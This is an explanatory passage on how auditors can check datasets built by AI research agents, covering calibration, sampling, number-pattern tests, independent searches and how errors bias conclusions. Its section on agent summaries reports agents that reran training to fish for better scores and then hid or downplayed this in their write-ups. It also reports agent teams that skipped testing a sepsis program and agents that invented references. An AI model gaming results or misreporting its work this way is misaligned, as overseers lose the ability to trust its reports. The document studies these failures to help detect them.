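Several AI rules apply only to models above a threshold of training compute. Companies know their own totals, so an outsider's bad estimate doesn't change which models a rule covers, but legislators choose the threshold partly from estimates for existing models. Anyone who believed the estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ for Opus 4 would have expected a threshold of 10²⁶ to cover it comfortably, and it probably didn't.

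A range matters more when the estimate is close to the threshold. Suppose outside estimates are typically off by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A model with an estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ then has about a one-in-six chance of being below 10²⁶. For a model with an estimate of 3 × 10²⁷, the chance is about one in a thousand, so the point estimate alone is good enough.

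IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the policy conclusions Anthropic draws from its own training figures. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs on its own could miss capable models. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, and has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which let companies train a more capable model with the same computing power. Even a threshold chosen with perfect data would therefore go out of date, and McCandlish wants rules to also consider what models can do.

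Proposed international agreements would slow AI development by monitoring large computing clusters. Contributors to the LessWrong discussion argued that a secret project would be easier to hide if capable models need less computing power than people thought. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing power the dangerous capabilities require. Nesov also said that the most powerful Claude models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations, since Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of them.

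### What a 90% range should mean

A set of 90% ranges is calibrated if 90% of them contain the true value. Testing this requires many entries with known answers, because a single range, such as 2 to 4.5 million people, either contains the true number or doesn't.

To test calibration, a researcher has the agent give a 90% range for, say, 100 entries whose true values people have established but the agent can't look up. If the ranges are calibrated, about 90 will contain the true value. The count can easily be 85 or 95 by chance, but 70 would mean the ranges are much too narrow. With only 20 entries, getting 16 instead of the expected 18 could easily be due to chance. The entries should also come from different sources, because errors tend to cluster within a source.

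Even when 90 of 100 ranges contain the truth, they can be poorly calibrated for some groups of entries. Suppose the ranges contain the truth for 78 of the 80 recent entries but only 12 of the 20 oldest. The total is exactly 90, but the ranges are too wide for recent years and far too narrow for early ones. An agent could also reach 90 by giving uselessly wide ranges for nine entries in ten and absurd ones for the rest, so between two calibrated methods, the one with narrower ranges is better.

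The range can also come from past errors. If the errors in the GDP test follow a bell curve, a 90% range would be about 5.8 points on either side of the model's answer in the 1970s and about 1.8 points in the 2010s. For a quarter in the 1970s with an answer of 3%, the range would run from about −2.8%, a deep slump, to about 8.8%, a strong boom, so it would be more accurate to enter the answer as unknown.

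Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, tested how well models estimate the accuracy of their own ratings. They had eight models rate texts for 14 qualities, such as politeness, funniness and hate speech, and compared the results with human ratings. Each model also stated the probability that its rating was within a preset distance of the human rating, such as 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100. If a model is calibrated, the ratings to which it assigns an 80% probability should fall within that distance 80% of the time.

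Their main measure, expected calibration error, groups ratings by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model states 90% confidence for 100 ratings and 60% for another 100, and gets half of each group right. The gaps are 40 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 25 points. The eight models had errors of 34 to 54 points. GPT-5-mini's ranking of the texts was closest to the human raters', but its calibration error was 47 points, so accurate ratings don't guarantee realistic confidence. The measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and GPT-5-nano was underconfident when rating how formal a text is.

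Wang and colleagues also asked each model the same question several times and measured confidence by how much its answers agreed. In a smaller sample, this measure was less well calibrated than the model's stated confidence for seven of the eight models. The result supports the suspicion that agreement between repeated answers says little about accuracy, though politeness and funniness are matters of taste, unlike a statistic such as GDP growth, which has an official value.

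Researchers often respond to uncertain data by keeping only the entries that a model labels with high confidence. Wang and colleagues tried this on about 4,000 sentences from the 2018–2020 minutes of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. They used GPT-5-nano to rate whether each sentence favoured tighter or looser policy, and measured how strongly the committee's stance was related to changes in consumer prices.

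| Ratings | Strength of the relationship |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.0855 |
| GPT-5-nano, all sentences | 0.0477 |
| GPT-5-nano, confidence above 90 only | 0.0261 |

The model's ratings gave a little over half of the human figure. Dropping the less confident ratings was supposed to clean the data, but it lowered the result to under a third of the human figure. Wang and colleagues blame poor calibration. They did not recalculate the human figure on the same reduced set of sentences, so part of the drop may come from which sentences remained.

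With 1,000 human-labelled examples for each dataset, standard statistical corrections cut calibration errors from over 40 points to about 3. They did so largely by giving nearly every rating the same confidence, close to the model's average accuracy. If a model is right 60% of the time, a confidence of 60% for every entry is perfectly calibrated. A researcher can use it to judge how far to trust the dataset as a whole, but not to decide which entries to check.

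## How auditors can detect the errors

An auditor without a list of right answers has to work from the sources, the codebook, the agent's logs and the numbers. Each test she can run detects some errors and misses others.

| Test | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Open the source | Fabricated sources | Real sources that don't support the entry |
| Find the quotation | Invented or altered quotations | Wrong unit, year or definition |
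| Recompute the value | Slips in arithmetic and conversion | Wrong inputs |
| Look for odd number patterns | Invented, copied or interpolated values | Invented values that look natural |
| Compare two searches | Omissions | Sources that neither search could reach |
| Plant known answers | Careless agents and checkers | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Collect entries again | Poor choices of source or definition | Mistakes that both collectors make |

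The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, often has to rely on other people's data. GAO's *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019) describes two ways auditors can check such data. They can trace entries back to their sources, which exposes false entries, or pick source documents and look for them in the dataset, which exposes omissions.

### Checking entries against their sources

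To check an entry, the auditor opens the cited source, finds the quotation in it and works out the value again under the codebook's rules. Software can do much of this for the whole dataset by requesting each link and searching the page for the quoted words, which costs almost nothing. Paywalls, scanned pages and websites that have changed since the agent read them cause false alarms, so a person must check whatever the software rejects.

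Recomputing the value catches errors that a text search can't. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), which accompanies the dataset behind the White House's 74% figure, includes a formula for the power that a computing system needs:

power = rated power of one chip × number of chips × 1.82 for other equipment × overhead of the building

The multiplier for the building's overhead, mostly cooling, averaged 1.14 in specialized AI data centres in 2023. Pilz and colleagues list Colossus, a system owned by the AI company xAI, with 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts. At 700 watts per chip, the rating of Nvidia's H100, the formula gives 290 megawatts, so the two entries are consistent. But if Colossus actually had 150,000 chips, both entries would be wrong and still consistent with each other.

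Two news articles may give the same chip count because their writers copied it from one press release. GAO therefore tells auditors to consider whether corroborating evidence is independent of the other sources, and warns that naming a source doesn't remove the need to check the data.

### How many entries to check

A person may need ten minutes or more for each entry, so auditors usually draw an audit sample, a random selection of entries that people check against the sources. If a share p of all the entries is wrong, the chance that n random entries contain no errors is

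(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of entries were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). An auditor who finds no errors in 300 entries can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For any sample with no errors, dividing 3 by the number of entries checked gives the approximate upper limit.

| Entries checked, with no errors found | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
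|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If she finds six errors in 300 entries, her best estimate is 2%, and the 95% range runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

The calculation works even when errors cluster, as they did on the warped scan of Texas counties, if the auditor draws entries at random from the full list. It fails if she saves time by checking every entry for a few countries, because the agent may have used good sources for those countries and bad ones for others.

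A dataset with a low overall error rate can also have a much higher rate in one part. Suppose 100 of a dataset's 1,000 entries date from before 1900. A random sample of 300 will include about 30 of them, and even if all 30 are correct, the error rate for the early period could still be nearly 10%. Anyone whose argument depends on the early period needs a separate sample from it.

The result covers only errors the auditor would notice. If she overlooks one error in five, finding none in a sample of 300 implies an error rate below about 1.2%, not 1%. She should also record the right value for each wrong entry, because researchers can later use the sample to correct their estimates.

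### Which entries to check first

A random sample gives every entry the same chance of being checked, but some entries affect the world total far more than others. Pilz and colleagues list Colossus as having the computing power of 200,000 H100 chips. The smallest systems that Epoch AI adds for the years after 2024 have the equivalent of 1,000. If the Colossus figure were double the true value, the world total would be too high by the computing power of 100 of those small systems. A random sample of 300 entries from a dataset of 1,000 would miss Colossus 70% of the time.

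To find the influential entries, an auditor can change each one by a plausible amount, recalculate the result and see how far it moves. A smaller entry can have more influence than a larger one if it is less certain. An entry of 500 that is reliable to within 10% can move a total by 50, while an entry of 100 whose true value might be 200 can move it by 100. If the final figure is a growth rate, the first and last years usually matter most.

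According to Pilz and colleagues, Epoch AI's staff rechecked more than 500 entries in the computing dataset, concentrating on especially large systems, outliers and most of the Chinese systems. This was sensible because large systems dominate the totals, outliers are more likely to be mistakes, and the Chinese entries affect the comparison with the United States. But an auditor can't assume that the other entries, which are smaller and more ordinary, have the same error rate. To get both an accurate total and an error rate for the whole dataset, an auditor has to check the influential entries and a random sample.

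### Patterns in the numbers

Sometimes an auditor can find suspicious entries without opening any sources. In a column of exact six- or seven-digit counts, such as census populations, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear in the last place about equally often. People who make up numbers tend to favour some digits, and a language model may do the same.

With 200 entries, each digit should come last about 20 times. To measure how uneven the digits are, a statistician calculates

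χ² = sum over the ten digits of (count − 20)² ÷ 20

For genuine counts, the result exceeds 16.9 only about 5% of the time. If 38 entries end in 0 and 18 end in each of the other digits, the result is 18.0, which is a reason to look at the entries that end in 0.

The digit test doesn't catch values that an agent calculated. An agent that interpolates between 10 million people in 1800 and 20 million in 1900 would enter 10,717,735 for 1810, 11,486,984 for 1820 and 12,311,444 for 1830. The last digits look natural, but the population grows by the same 7.18% every decade, which no real population does for a century.

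Growth rates can also be suspiciously round. If an auditor calculates yearly growth rates from 40 years of output figures and rounds them to one decimal place, about four should end in .0. If 15 do, somebody probably chose the growth rates first and calculated the output from them.

How suspicious a repeated value is depends on how many values are possible. If n entries could each take any of N values with equal probability, the expected number of matching pairs is

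n(n − 1) ÷ 2N

For 200 entries that could each be any number up to a million, the formula gives 0.02 matching pairs, so even one match is worth checking. For 200 whole percentages, it gives about 200 matching pairs, so matches are not evidence of error. Repeats are also normal in a column about laws, since many laws stay the same for decades. Most of the Seshat entries for China's Middle Yellow River Valley would have failed a test for repeats, but only their missing sources show that the repeats were a problem.

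Honest work often triggers these warning signs. Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese systems and rounds their numbers to one significant figure, to protect its sources and to give owners less reason to take information offline. A digit test would flag nearly all of these entries. Where Epoch has no published cost for a system, it multiplies the price of the chips by 1.64 and 1.23 for other hardware and by 0.85 for a bulk discount. The total in those rows is therefore always about 1.71 times the price of the chips, which would look suspicious to an auditor who hadn't read the documentation. Historians also interpolate, and many publish rounded growth rates because their evidence doesn't support more precise ones.

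For very old data, the digit test works in reverse. Population estimates for 1500 should end in several zeros, so a column with evenly spread last digits suggests false precision. In every case, the pattern is only a reason to check the source. An agent that invents natural-looking numbers will pass all of these tests.

### Estimating what the search missed

To estimate omissions, an auditor can run a second, independent search and see how much the two overlap. If one search finds 60 relevant sources, the other finds 50, and 40 of these are the same, the estimated total is

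60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75

The second search found 40 of the first search's 60 sources, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of everything else, its 50 sources are two thirds of the total, so the total is 75. The two searches found 70 different sources between them, so about five are still missing. Allowing for chance alone, the true total could be anywhere from 70 to about 81.

The method assumes that a source's chance of turning up in one search doesn't depend on whether it turned up in the other. Two agents that use the same search engine break this assumption because they see the same pages near the top of the results. Two copies of the same model also break it because they tend to choose similar search terms and stop searching at similar points. Suppose 100 sources exist, and each search finds 90% of the 60 easy ones but only 10% of the 40 hard ones.

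| | Easy sources | Hard sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exist | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Found by each search | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| Found by both | 48.6 | 0.4 | 49 |

The estimate is 58 × 58 ÷ 49, or about 69. Since the searches found 67 sources between them, the auditor would conclude that two were missing when 33 were.

A second search should therefore differ from the first as much as possible, using another search engine, another model and perhaps a librarian. But if one search covers English sources and the other covers Hindi ones, they may have few documents in common, and the estimate will be too high. It will also be too high if the auditor doesn't notice that two web addresses lead to the same report, or if either search includes irrelevant documents.

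To count what companies keep secret, an auditor needs a total from another source, because no pair of searches will find it. Epoch AI compared the chips in its dataset with outside estimates of how many exist, and concluded that the dataset covered between 20% and 37% of Nvidia's H100s but less than 4% of the chips Google designs for itself. Coverage by company ranged from 43% for Meta to none for Apple.

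These comparisons are also relevant to the American share. Epoch's dataset covers about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China, which suggests that it badly understates China's share. But measured against an estimate from the research firm IDC, it covers 10–20% of China's total computing power, the same range as for the world. Either the Chinese systems in the dataset mostly use other chips or one of the outside estimates is wrong. If the 10–20% range is right for both China and the world, China's true share could be anywhere from half to double its share in the dataset.

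### Planted answers and repeat collection

An auditor can measure an agent's accuracy by adding questions with known answers to its normal work. The answers should not be online, or the agent might find the answer key instead of doing the research. The planted questions should look like the rest and be just as hard. An agent that correctly answers 48 of 50 planted questions about national budgets may still do badly on questions about local ones.

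The answer key can be wrong too. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the test's problems, yet a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, even a perfect agent will score only 95%, so an auditor should recheck the key whenever a careful agent disagrees with it.

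Auditors can test the checkers themselves by planting errors. A colleague changes a year, swaps two countries' values or attaches a real but irrelevant source, and the auditor counts how many of the changes the checkers find. Somebody must keep a list of the planted errors and remove them afterwards.

To check whether the agent chose the right source, a person has to collect some of the entries again. This person should get the codebook and the name of the country, but not the agent's answer or source. Someone who sees a figure beside an official-looking report will probably confirm that the report contains it, and may never learn that the ministry later published a corrected version.

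When the agent and the person disagree, either could be wrong, so a third person has to settle the difference. In the German patent project, the researchers at first suspected the model of inventing patents that their assistants had skipped. If the agent and the person each independently make mistakes in 5% of entries, they will disagree on nearly 10%, about twice the agent's error rate. Agreement is stronger evidence that an entry is correct, unless an ambiguous codebook or a mistake on an official website misled both collectors in the same way.

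### Agents as checkers

This checking takes a lot of time, but agents can reduce it by doing some of the work. The tax trial's design included a separate agent to verify entries, but its designers did not run that stage. Such an agent's usefulness depends mainly on its false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong entries that it passes as correct.

Suppose 80 of 1,000 entries are wrong, and the checking agent has a false-acceptance rate of 30%. It flags 56 of the wrong entries and passes 24. If it also flags 5% of the correct ones, people have to review 102 entries instead of 1,000. A second checker with the same rate would reduce the remaining errors from 24 to about 7, but only if it makes different mistakes. If both checkers run on the same model and misread the same kind of table, the second may pass all 24.

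Agents find errors that people have missed. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that checks each task in AI tests for unstated assumptions, incomplete instructions and faulty scoring. They argue that human annotators can't reliably catch such defects in complex tasks. In the automated dataset factory, an AI review found the contradiction in the grants data after another AI reviewer had approved the data.

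*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, June 2026), a study of AI-assisted social science, shows the limits more clearly. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 200 complete research projects with four existing datasets, from British health data to population registers from Qing-dynasty China. In half of the runs, the agents did everything, including writing the code. In the other half, fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and the decision to publish. Three experts then found critical failures in 72 of the 100 unsupervised runs and 16 of the 100 supervised ones.

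Both groups included AI agents that criticized the method and reviewed the draft. The unsupervised system moved on to the next stage regardless of what they wrote, so their criticism may have been good even though 72% of the runs failed. Invented references and facts were the main problem in 21 of the unsupervised runs and 3 of the supervised ones. The gap in failure rates was largest for the Qing registers, where 88% of unsupervised runs and 16% of supervised runs failed.

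In another 80 runs, Zhu and colleagues switched the two safeguards on and off separately.

| Share of runs with a critical failure | Human approval | No human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Each figure comes from 20 runs, so a difference of five percentage points amounts to a single run. The table supports using both safeguards but doesn't reliably show which one helps more.

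The 16% failure rate counts a run that a person stopped as a success, which is reasonable for judging what gets published. But the experts found a credible research design in only 65 of the 100 supervised runs, so at least 19 runs with weak designs did not count as failures, presumably because a person had stopped them. If so, the supervised process accepted 16 of at least 35 flawed projects, a false-acceptance rate of up to 46%. Supervision still helped a great deal, since only 31 of the unsupervised runs had a credible design. The experts were not supposed to know which group a run belonged to, but a file that ends with a person's refusal to publish shows that the run was supervised.

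Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long people spent on each decision, so an auditor can't tell from the study how much time the improvement took. Their agents also analysed existing datasets and did not build new ones.

Adding agents doesn't necessarily lead to more checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same software job to one Claude agent and to a team of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both.

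With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. The team's agents were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the five models, but it shrank to 4 after Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for those three behaviours.

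Reviews by separate agents, fellow programmers or the manager did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down what a safe system must do and make one agent responsible for the whole program, with permission to change any part of it.

The explanation for the gap is less certain than the gap itself. Srinivasan and colleagues used another Claude model to look for the three behaviours in the logs, and they gave it each run's result in advance. It had to quote evidence, but it may still have searched harder for neglect in the bad runs. In a second task, on recommending news articles, the behaviours clearly explained the gap for only one model. The goals also conflicted, so a program that caught fewer cases saved money, and a low score partly reflects a different choice between those goals,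 not just an error.

A dataset built by a team could easily have a similar problem. If a different agent fills in each column, each may check its own work without any of them noticing that a country's exports exceed its total output. A sensible precaution is to give one agent the complete table, a written definition of an error and permission to correct any column, though these experiments did not test this on datasets.

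An agent's own summary is poor evidence that it did the work properly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes an Epoch AI experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a better way of training a language model. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would eventually produce a better score. Their logs show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also made existing methods sound new.

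Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all the agents' research, and leave open whether the agents were cheating or confused. An agent that builds a dataset could similarly run a search five times and report only the figure that fits. The final table would not show the other four results, so an auditor should compare it with the search log.

Audits can mislead in a similar way. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, argue that an audit's conclusion can result from hidden details of its software that don't show in the reported numbers. They identify five kinds of failure and demonstrate each in their own audit. Auditors can reduce the risk by publishing their code, the entries they sampled and their verdict on each.

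### How GAO and Epoch AI do it

GAO judges whether data are good enough for a particular purpose. Its auditors normally begin by interviewing the people who run the database, reading the documentation and running basic tests for duplicate records, missing values, impossible dates and numbers outside the expected range. If doubts remain, they trace a random sample of records to the source documents. How much they check depends on how important the data are to the report, how strong the other evidence is and how much harm a mistake could cause. A report that only needs to establish that charities could shelter 400,000 to 500,000 people after a disaster may need less checking than one that gives an exact figure.

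The auditors finally judge the data reliable enough for the purpose, not reliable enough, or of undetermined reliability. They use the last verdict when, for example, a foreign government won't explain how it collected its figures. Data can contain errors and still be reliable enough, as long as a reasonable person who knew about the errors would not doubt the finding. If the data fall short, the auditors can report them less precisely ("about 100,000 students"), look for other evidence or change the question. The audit team makes this decision, even if the person who requested the report wants the numbers.

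GAO wrote the guide in 2019 for databases that organizations maintain. Much of it also applies to agents, but an agent has no long-serving data manager for an auditor to interview. The auditor has to rely on the codebook and the search log instead, and without them would often have to reach the verdict "undetermined".

Epoch AI's datasets include some of the information an auditor needs. In the computing dataset, its staff explain their estimates in a notes field and lower a certainty rating when the evidence is weak. Epoch recommends a processed version that leaves out rumours and possible duplicates, but it also publishes the raw data, so outsiders can see what it removed. Since June 2024, Epoch has defined the confidence ratings in its database of AI models by 90% ranges. If a company later reveals the true figure for a model, anyone can check whether it falls within the range.

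Epoch's precautions for China make outside audits harder, because an outsider can't trace an entry to its source without the system's name. Epoch may give trusted researchers the full data on request, which allows some independent checking without exposing the sources to everyone.

### An audit plan for 1,000 entries

Suppose a research agent has filled in 10 variables for each of 100 countries, and a ministry wants to base a forecast on the data. The plan below assumes that checking an ordinary entry takes 10 minutes, checking an influential one takes 20, and collecting an entry again from scratch takes 45.

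| Step | Hours | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the intended conclusion and what counts as an error | 4 | How large an error would matter |
| Run software on all entries to test links, quotations, sums, duplicates and digit patterns, then follow up the alarms | 14 | Whether the sources and quotations exist |
| Check the 50 most influential entries | 17 | Whether the figures behind the conclusion are right |
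| Check 300 random entries with 30 planted errors mixed in | 55 | The error rate, and how many errors the checkers overlook |
| Collect 40 entries again without seeing the agent's answers, and settle the differences | 35 | Whether the agent chose suitable sources |
| Search again with a different engine and model, and compare the sources | 12 | Roughly how many sources are missing, probably an underestimate |
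| Test a checking agent on the sample, run it on the remaining entries and check what it flags | 10 | Where some of the remaining errors are |
| Write up the results | 5 | A verdict on each variable |

The total is 152 hours, or nearly four weeks of full-time work. At least two people have to share it, because nobody can search fairly for errors they planted themselves.

If the checkers find all the planted errors and no others, the dataset probably has at most eight wrong entries. This is slightly lower than the 1% in the earlier table because the sample covers almost a third of the dataset. If they find six real errors, the remaining 700 entries probably contain about 14 more. A checking agent that misses 30% of errors would flag about ten of these and miss four. But with only 30 planted errors to measure it on, an agent with a measured miss rate of 30% could have a true rate from about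 15% to 50%.

If they find 30 real errors, correcting entries one at a time is probably the wrong approach, because many of the errors may have the same cause, such as a codebook rule that doesn't distinguish calendar years from financial years. The researchers should fix the rule, run the agent again and let the auditor draw a new sample, because the old sample no longer represents the dataset.

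An auditor with only 27 hours could check the 50 influential entries and 60 random ones. If she finds no errors, she can estimate that the error rate is below about 5%, which may be enough for a forecast that needs only a rough average. This check would not detect missing sources, so she should give a verdict of "undetermined" on any claim that depends on the list being complete.

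## How errors in entries change the conclusion

If an audit finds that 2% of a dataset's entries are wrong, a policymaker still can't tell how wrong a forecast based on the dataset is. Suppose 100 countries each spent $50 million on AI research, and an agent gets two of the entries wrong, an error rate of 2%. If both are off by $1 million, the average changes by $20,000 at most. If the agent instead enters both in thousands of dollars in a column of millions, each becomes 50,000 and the average rises from $50 million to $1,049 million.

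Even when every error is small, it matters which entries are wrong. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a study of whether a new antibiotic causes more side effects than an older one. Three imaginary AI annotators read 10,000 patients' records and noted whether each patient had a side effect. The new drug's true effect was 1.0 on the study's scale.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
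|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses side effects mostly in patients on the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses side effects mostly in patients on the older drug | 93.8% | 1.43 |

In Yang and Wang's simulation, the least accurate annotator's entries led to the conclusion closest to the truth. Yang and Wang chose the error patterns to show that this can happen, so the simulation doesn't measure how often real agents behave this way.

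### Random errors shrink a relationship

Measurement error is classical if it is random, averages zero, and is unrelated to the true value and to everything else in the analysis. Such errors largely cancel out in an average, but they cause a predictable bias in a regression, which estimates how much one quantity changes when another rises by one unit.

Suppose a researcher compares AI adoption with productivity across countries, using adoption rates that an agent collected. The slope is the difference in productivity that goes with one extra point of adoption. With classical errors in the adoption column, she will get

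estimated slope = true slope × variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. If the true adoption rates have a variance of 4, the errors have a variance of 1 and the true slope is 2, her estimate will be 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 1.6. The errors spread out the recorded adoption rates without changing productivity, so each recorded point of adoption appears to matter less.

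Adding more countries won't remove the bias, because a larger sample only brings the estimate closer to 1.6. But if an audit shows that the errors have a variance of 1, the researcher can divide 1.6 by 0.8 to recover the true slope of 2.

Classical errors in the productivity column would make the estimate less certain but wouldn't bias it. Errors in yes-or-no outcomes can't be classical. They always depend on the true value, because a wrong "yes" can only be a true "no". That is why random mistakes shrank the drug's estimated effect from 1.0 to 0.62.

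A systematic error can also leave a conclusion unchanged. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) uses simulated data to illustrate that adding the same amount to every value of a predictor leaves the slope essentially unchanged. If an agent overstates every country's adoption rate by five points, the average will be five points too high, but the differences between countries will still be right.

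### Errors that follow a pattern

Non-classical errors are related to the true value or to another variable in the analysis. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that they can bias a result in any direction and even reverse its sign. When the agent collected the outcome, the rule for the bias is simple:

measured difference between two groups = true difference + difference between the groups' average errors

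Suppose half of all countries subsidize business use of AI, and 22% of firms in those countries use AI, compared with 20% elsewhere. The true difference is two percentage points.

| Average error, subsidy countries | Average error, other countries | Measured difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 point | −1 point | 4 points | Effect doubled |
| −1 point | +1 point | 0 points | Effect hidden |
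| −2 points | +2 points | −2 points | Effect reversed |

In every row, the errors average zero across the whole dataset, so the world average would be correct. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) derives the same result for AI models that stand in for survey respondents.

Patterns like these can easily arise if agents find different kinds of sources for different countries. The White House report gave US adoption figures from 10% to 78%, depending on the definition. If an agent finds official surveys with strict definitions for the countries with subsidies, and industry surveys with loose definitions for the others, the subsidies will seem to reduce adoption. Reconstructed population series can also have non-classical errors, for example if historians undercount populations most in the earliest centuries.

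Yang and Wang also repeated two published studies with real models. One was a trial of reading lessons with 5,494 pupils in 30 American elementary schools. When people graded the pupils' essays, the lessons had an effect size of 0.44. When eight language models graded them, the effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The conclusion that the lessons helped was the same with every grader, but a school district comparing their benefit with their cost would get very different answers depending on the grader.

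Agreement with the human graders was a poor guide to which model's effect would come closest. The model whose scores correlated most strongly with theirs (0.73) gave a fairly small effect, and the model that gave an effect of 0.35 had a correlation of only 0.65.

The other study found that Russian state television tends to credit the country's officials for good economic news and blame outside forces for bad news. Some models reproduced this pattern. Results from others suggested the opposite, that officials were more likely to be blamed for bad news.

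### A silent mistake that reversed a result

In July 2026, *Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reported a test with British survey data that traced one such reversal to a single coding mistake. The test used eight open-weight models, which researchers can download and run on their own computers. Nixon and colleagues gave the models the files of a survey that has followed young people in England from age 14 to 32. The models had to write code that turned the raw answers into 102 clean variables. Experienced researchers had already done the same work, so Nixon and colleagues could compare every cell with theirs.

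The best model, Gemma 4 31B, got 86% of the variables right. Ministral 3 14B got 53%, the lowest share among the seven models that produced usable output. Nixon and colleagues then ran six simple regressions on each of these two models' data. Gemma's data gave exactly the same coefficients as the researchers' data in all six. Ministral's data gave these results for income at age 32, with 95% ranges in brackets:

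| Difference in income | Researchers' data | Ministral's data |
|---|---|---|
| In paid work at 19, compared with others | −£38.64 (−£64 to −£12) | +£10.60 (−£15 to £36) |
| White, compared with Black African | +£54 (−£6 to £114) | +£165 (£106 to £224) |
| Men, compared with women | +£46 (£25 to £67) | +£38 (£17 to £59) |

In the researchers' data, people who had a job at 19 earned less at 32, possibly because many of those without a job were still studying. In Ministral's data they earned more, but the range for the difference includes zero, so a careful analyst would report no clear difference rather than a benefit from early work. The error in the second row is arguably worse, because the researchers' data show no clear gap and Ministral's data show a large and apparently certain one.

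Ministral coded some missing incomes as 1 instead of −1. The survey recorded income in bands, so this probably put people with no recorded income in the lowest band. A group with more missing answers would then look poorer than it was. The code ran without warnings and the data looked normal.

Other mistakes had little or no effect on the results. Ministral also mishandled missing answers about sex, but it generally didn't confuse men with women, and the difference in body mass index between them changed only from −0.68 to −0.66. Gemma's ethnicity variable used different category labels from the researchers' version, but this didn't affect the regressions. The six regressions covered only a few of the variables, though, so Gemma's other mistakes could still matter in a different analysis.

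### Why more agents don't cancel shared errors

People often run several unreliable agents and average their answers, which reduces the errors that differ from agent to agent but not the ones they share. Suppose 20% of a country's firms use AI, but the surveys that are easiest to find leave out small firms, which use it less. Five agents might report 28%, 29%, 30%, 31% and 32%. Their average is 30%, and fifty agents would probably average about 30% too. Similarly, the eight models that graded the pupils' essays all gave estimates below the human one, so no average of them could have reached it.

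Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a group of models provides. If k models have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even a thousand models would be worth fewer than 2.6.

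The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

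Models can also make the same errors on questions that aren't ambiguous. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

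Shared errors also weaken the use of one model to check another. Suppose one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and a second accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 0.5%. If the second model's errors are all among the first one's, both will accept 5%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between:

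share both accept = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0.3, about 2.5% of false claims will get past both models, five times as many as if the errors were independent.

Gorbett and colleagues inferred each model's judgement from its internal activity and found that pairing models from different families did little to stop both from accepting the same false claims. With one method, mixed pairs had a lower error correlation (0.26 instead of 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. More accurate checkers would probably help more.

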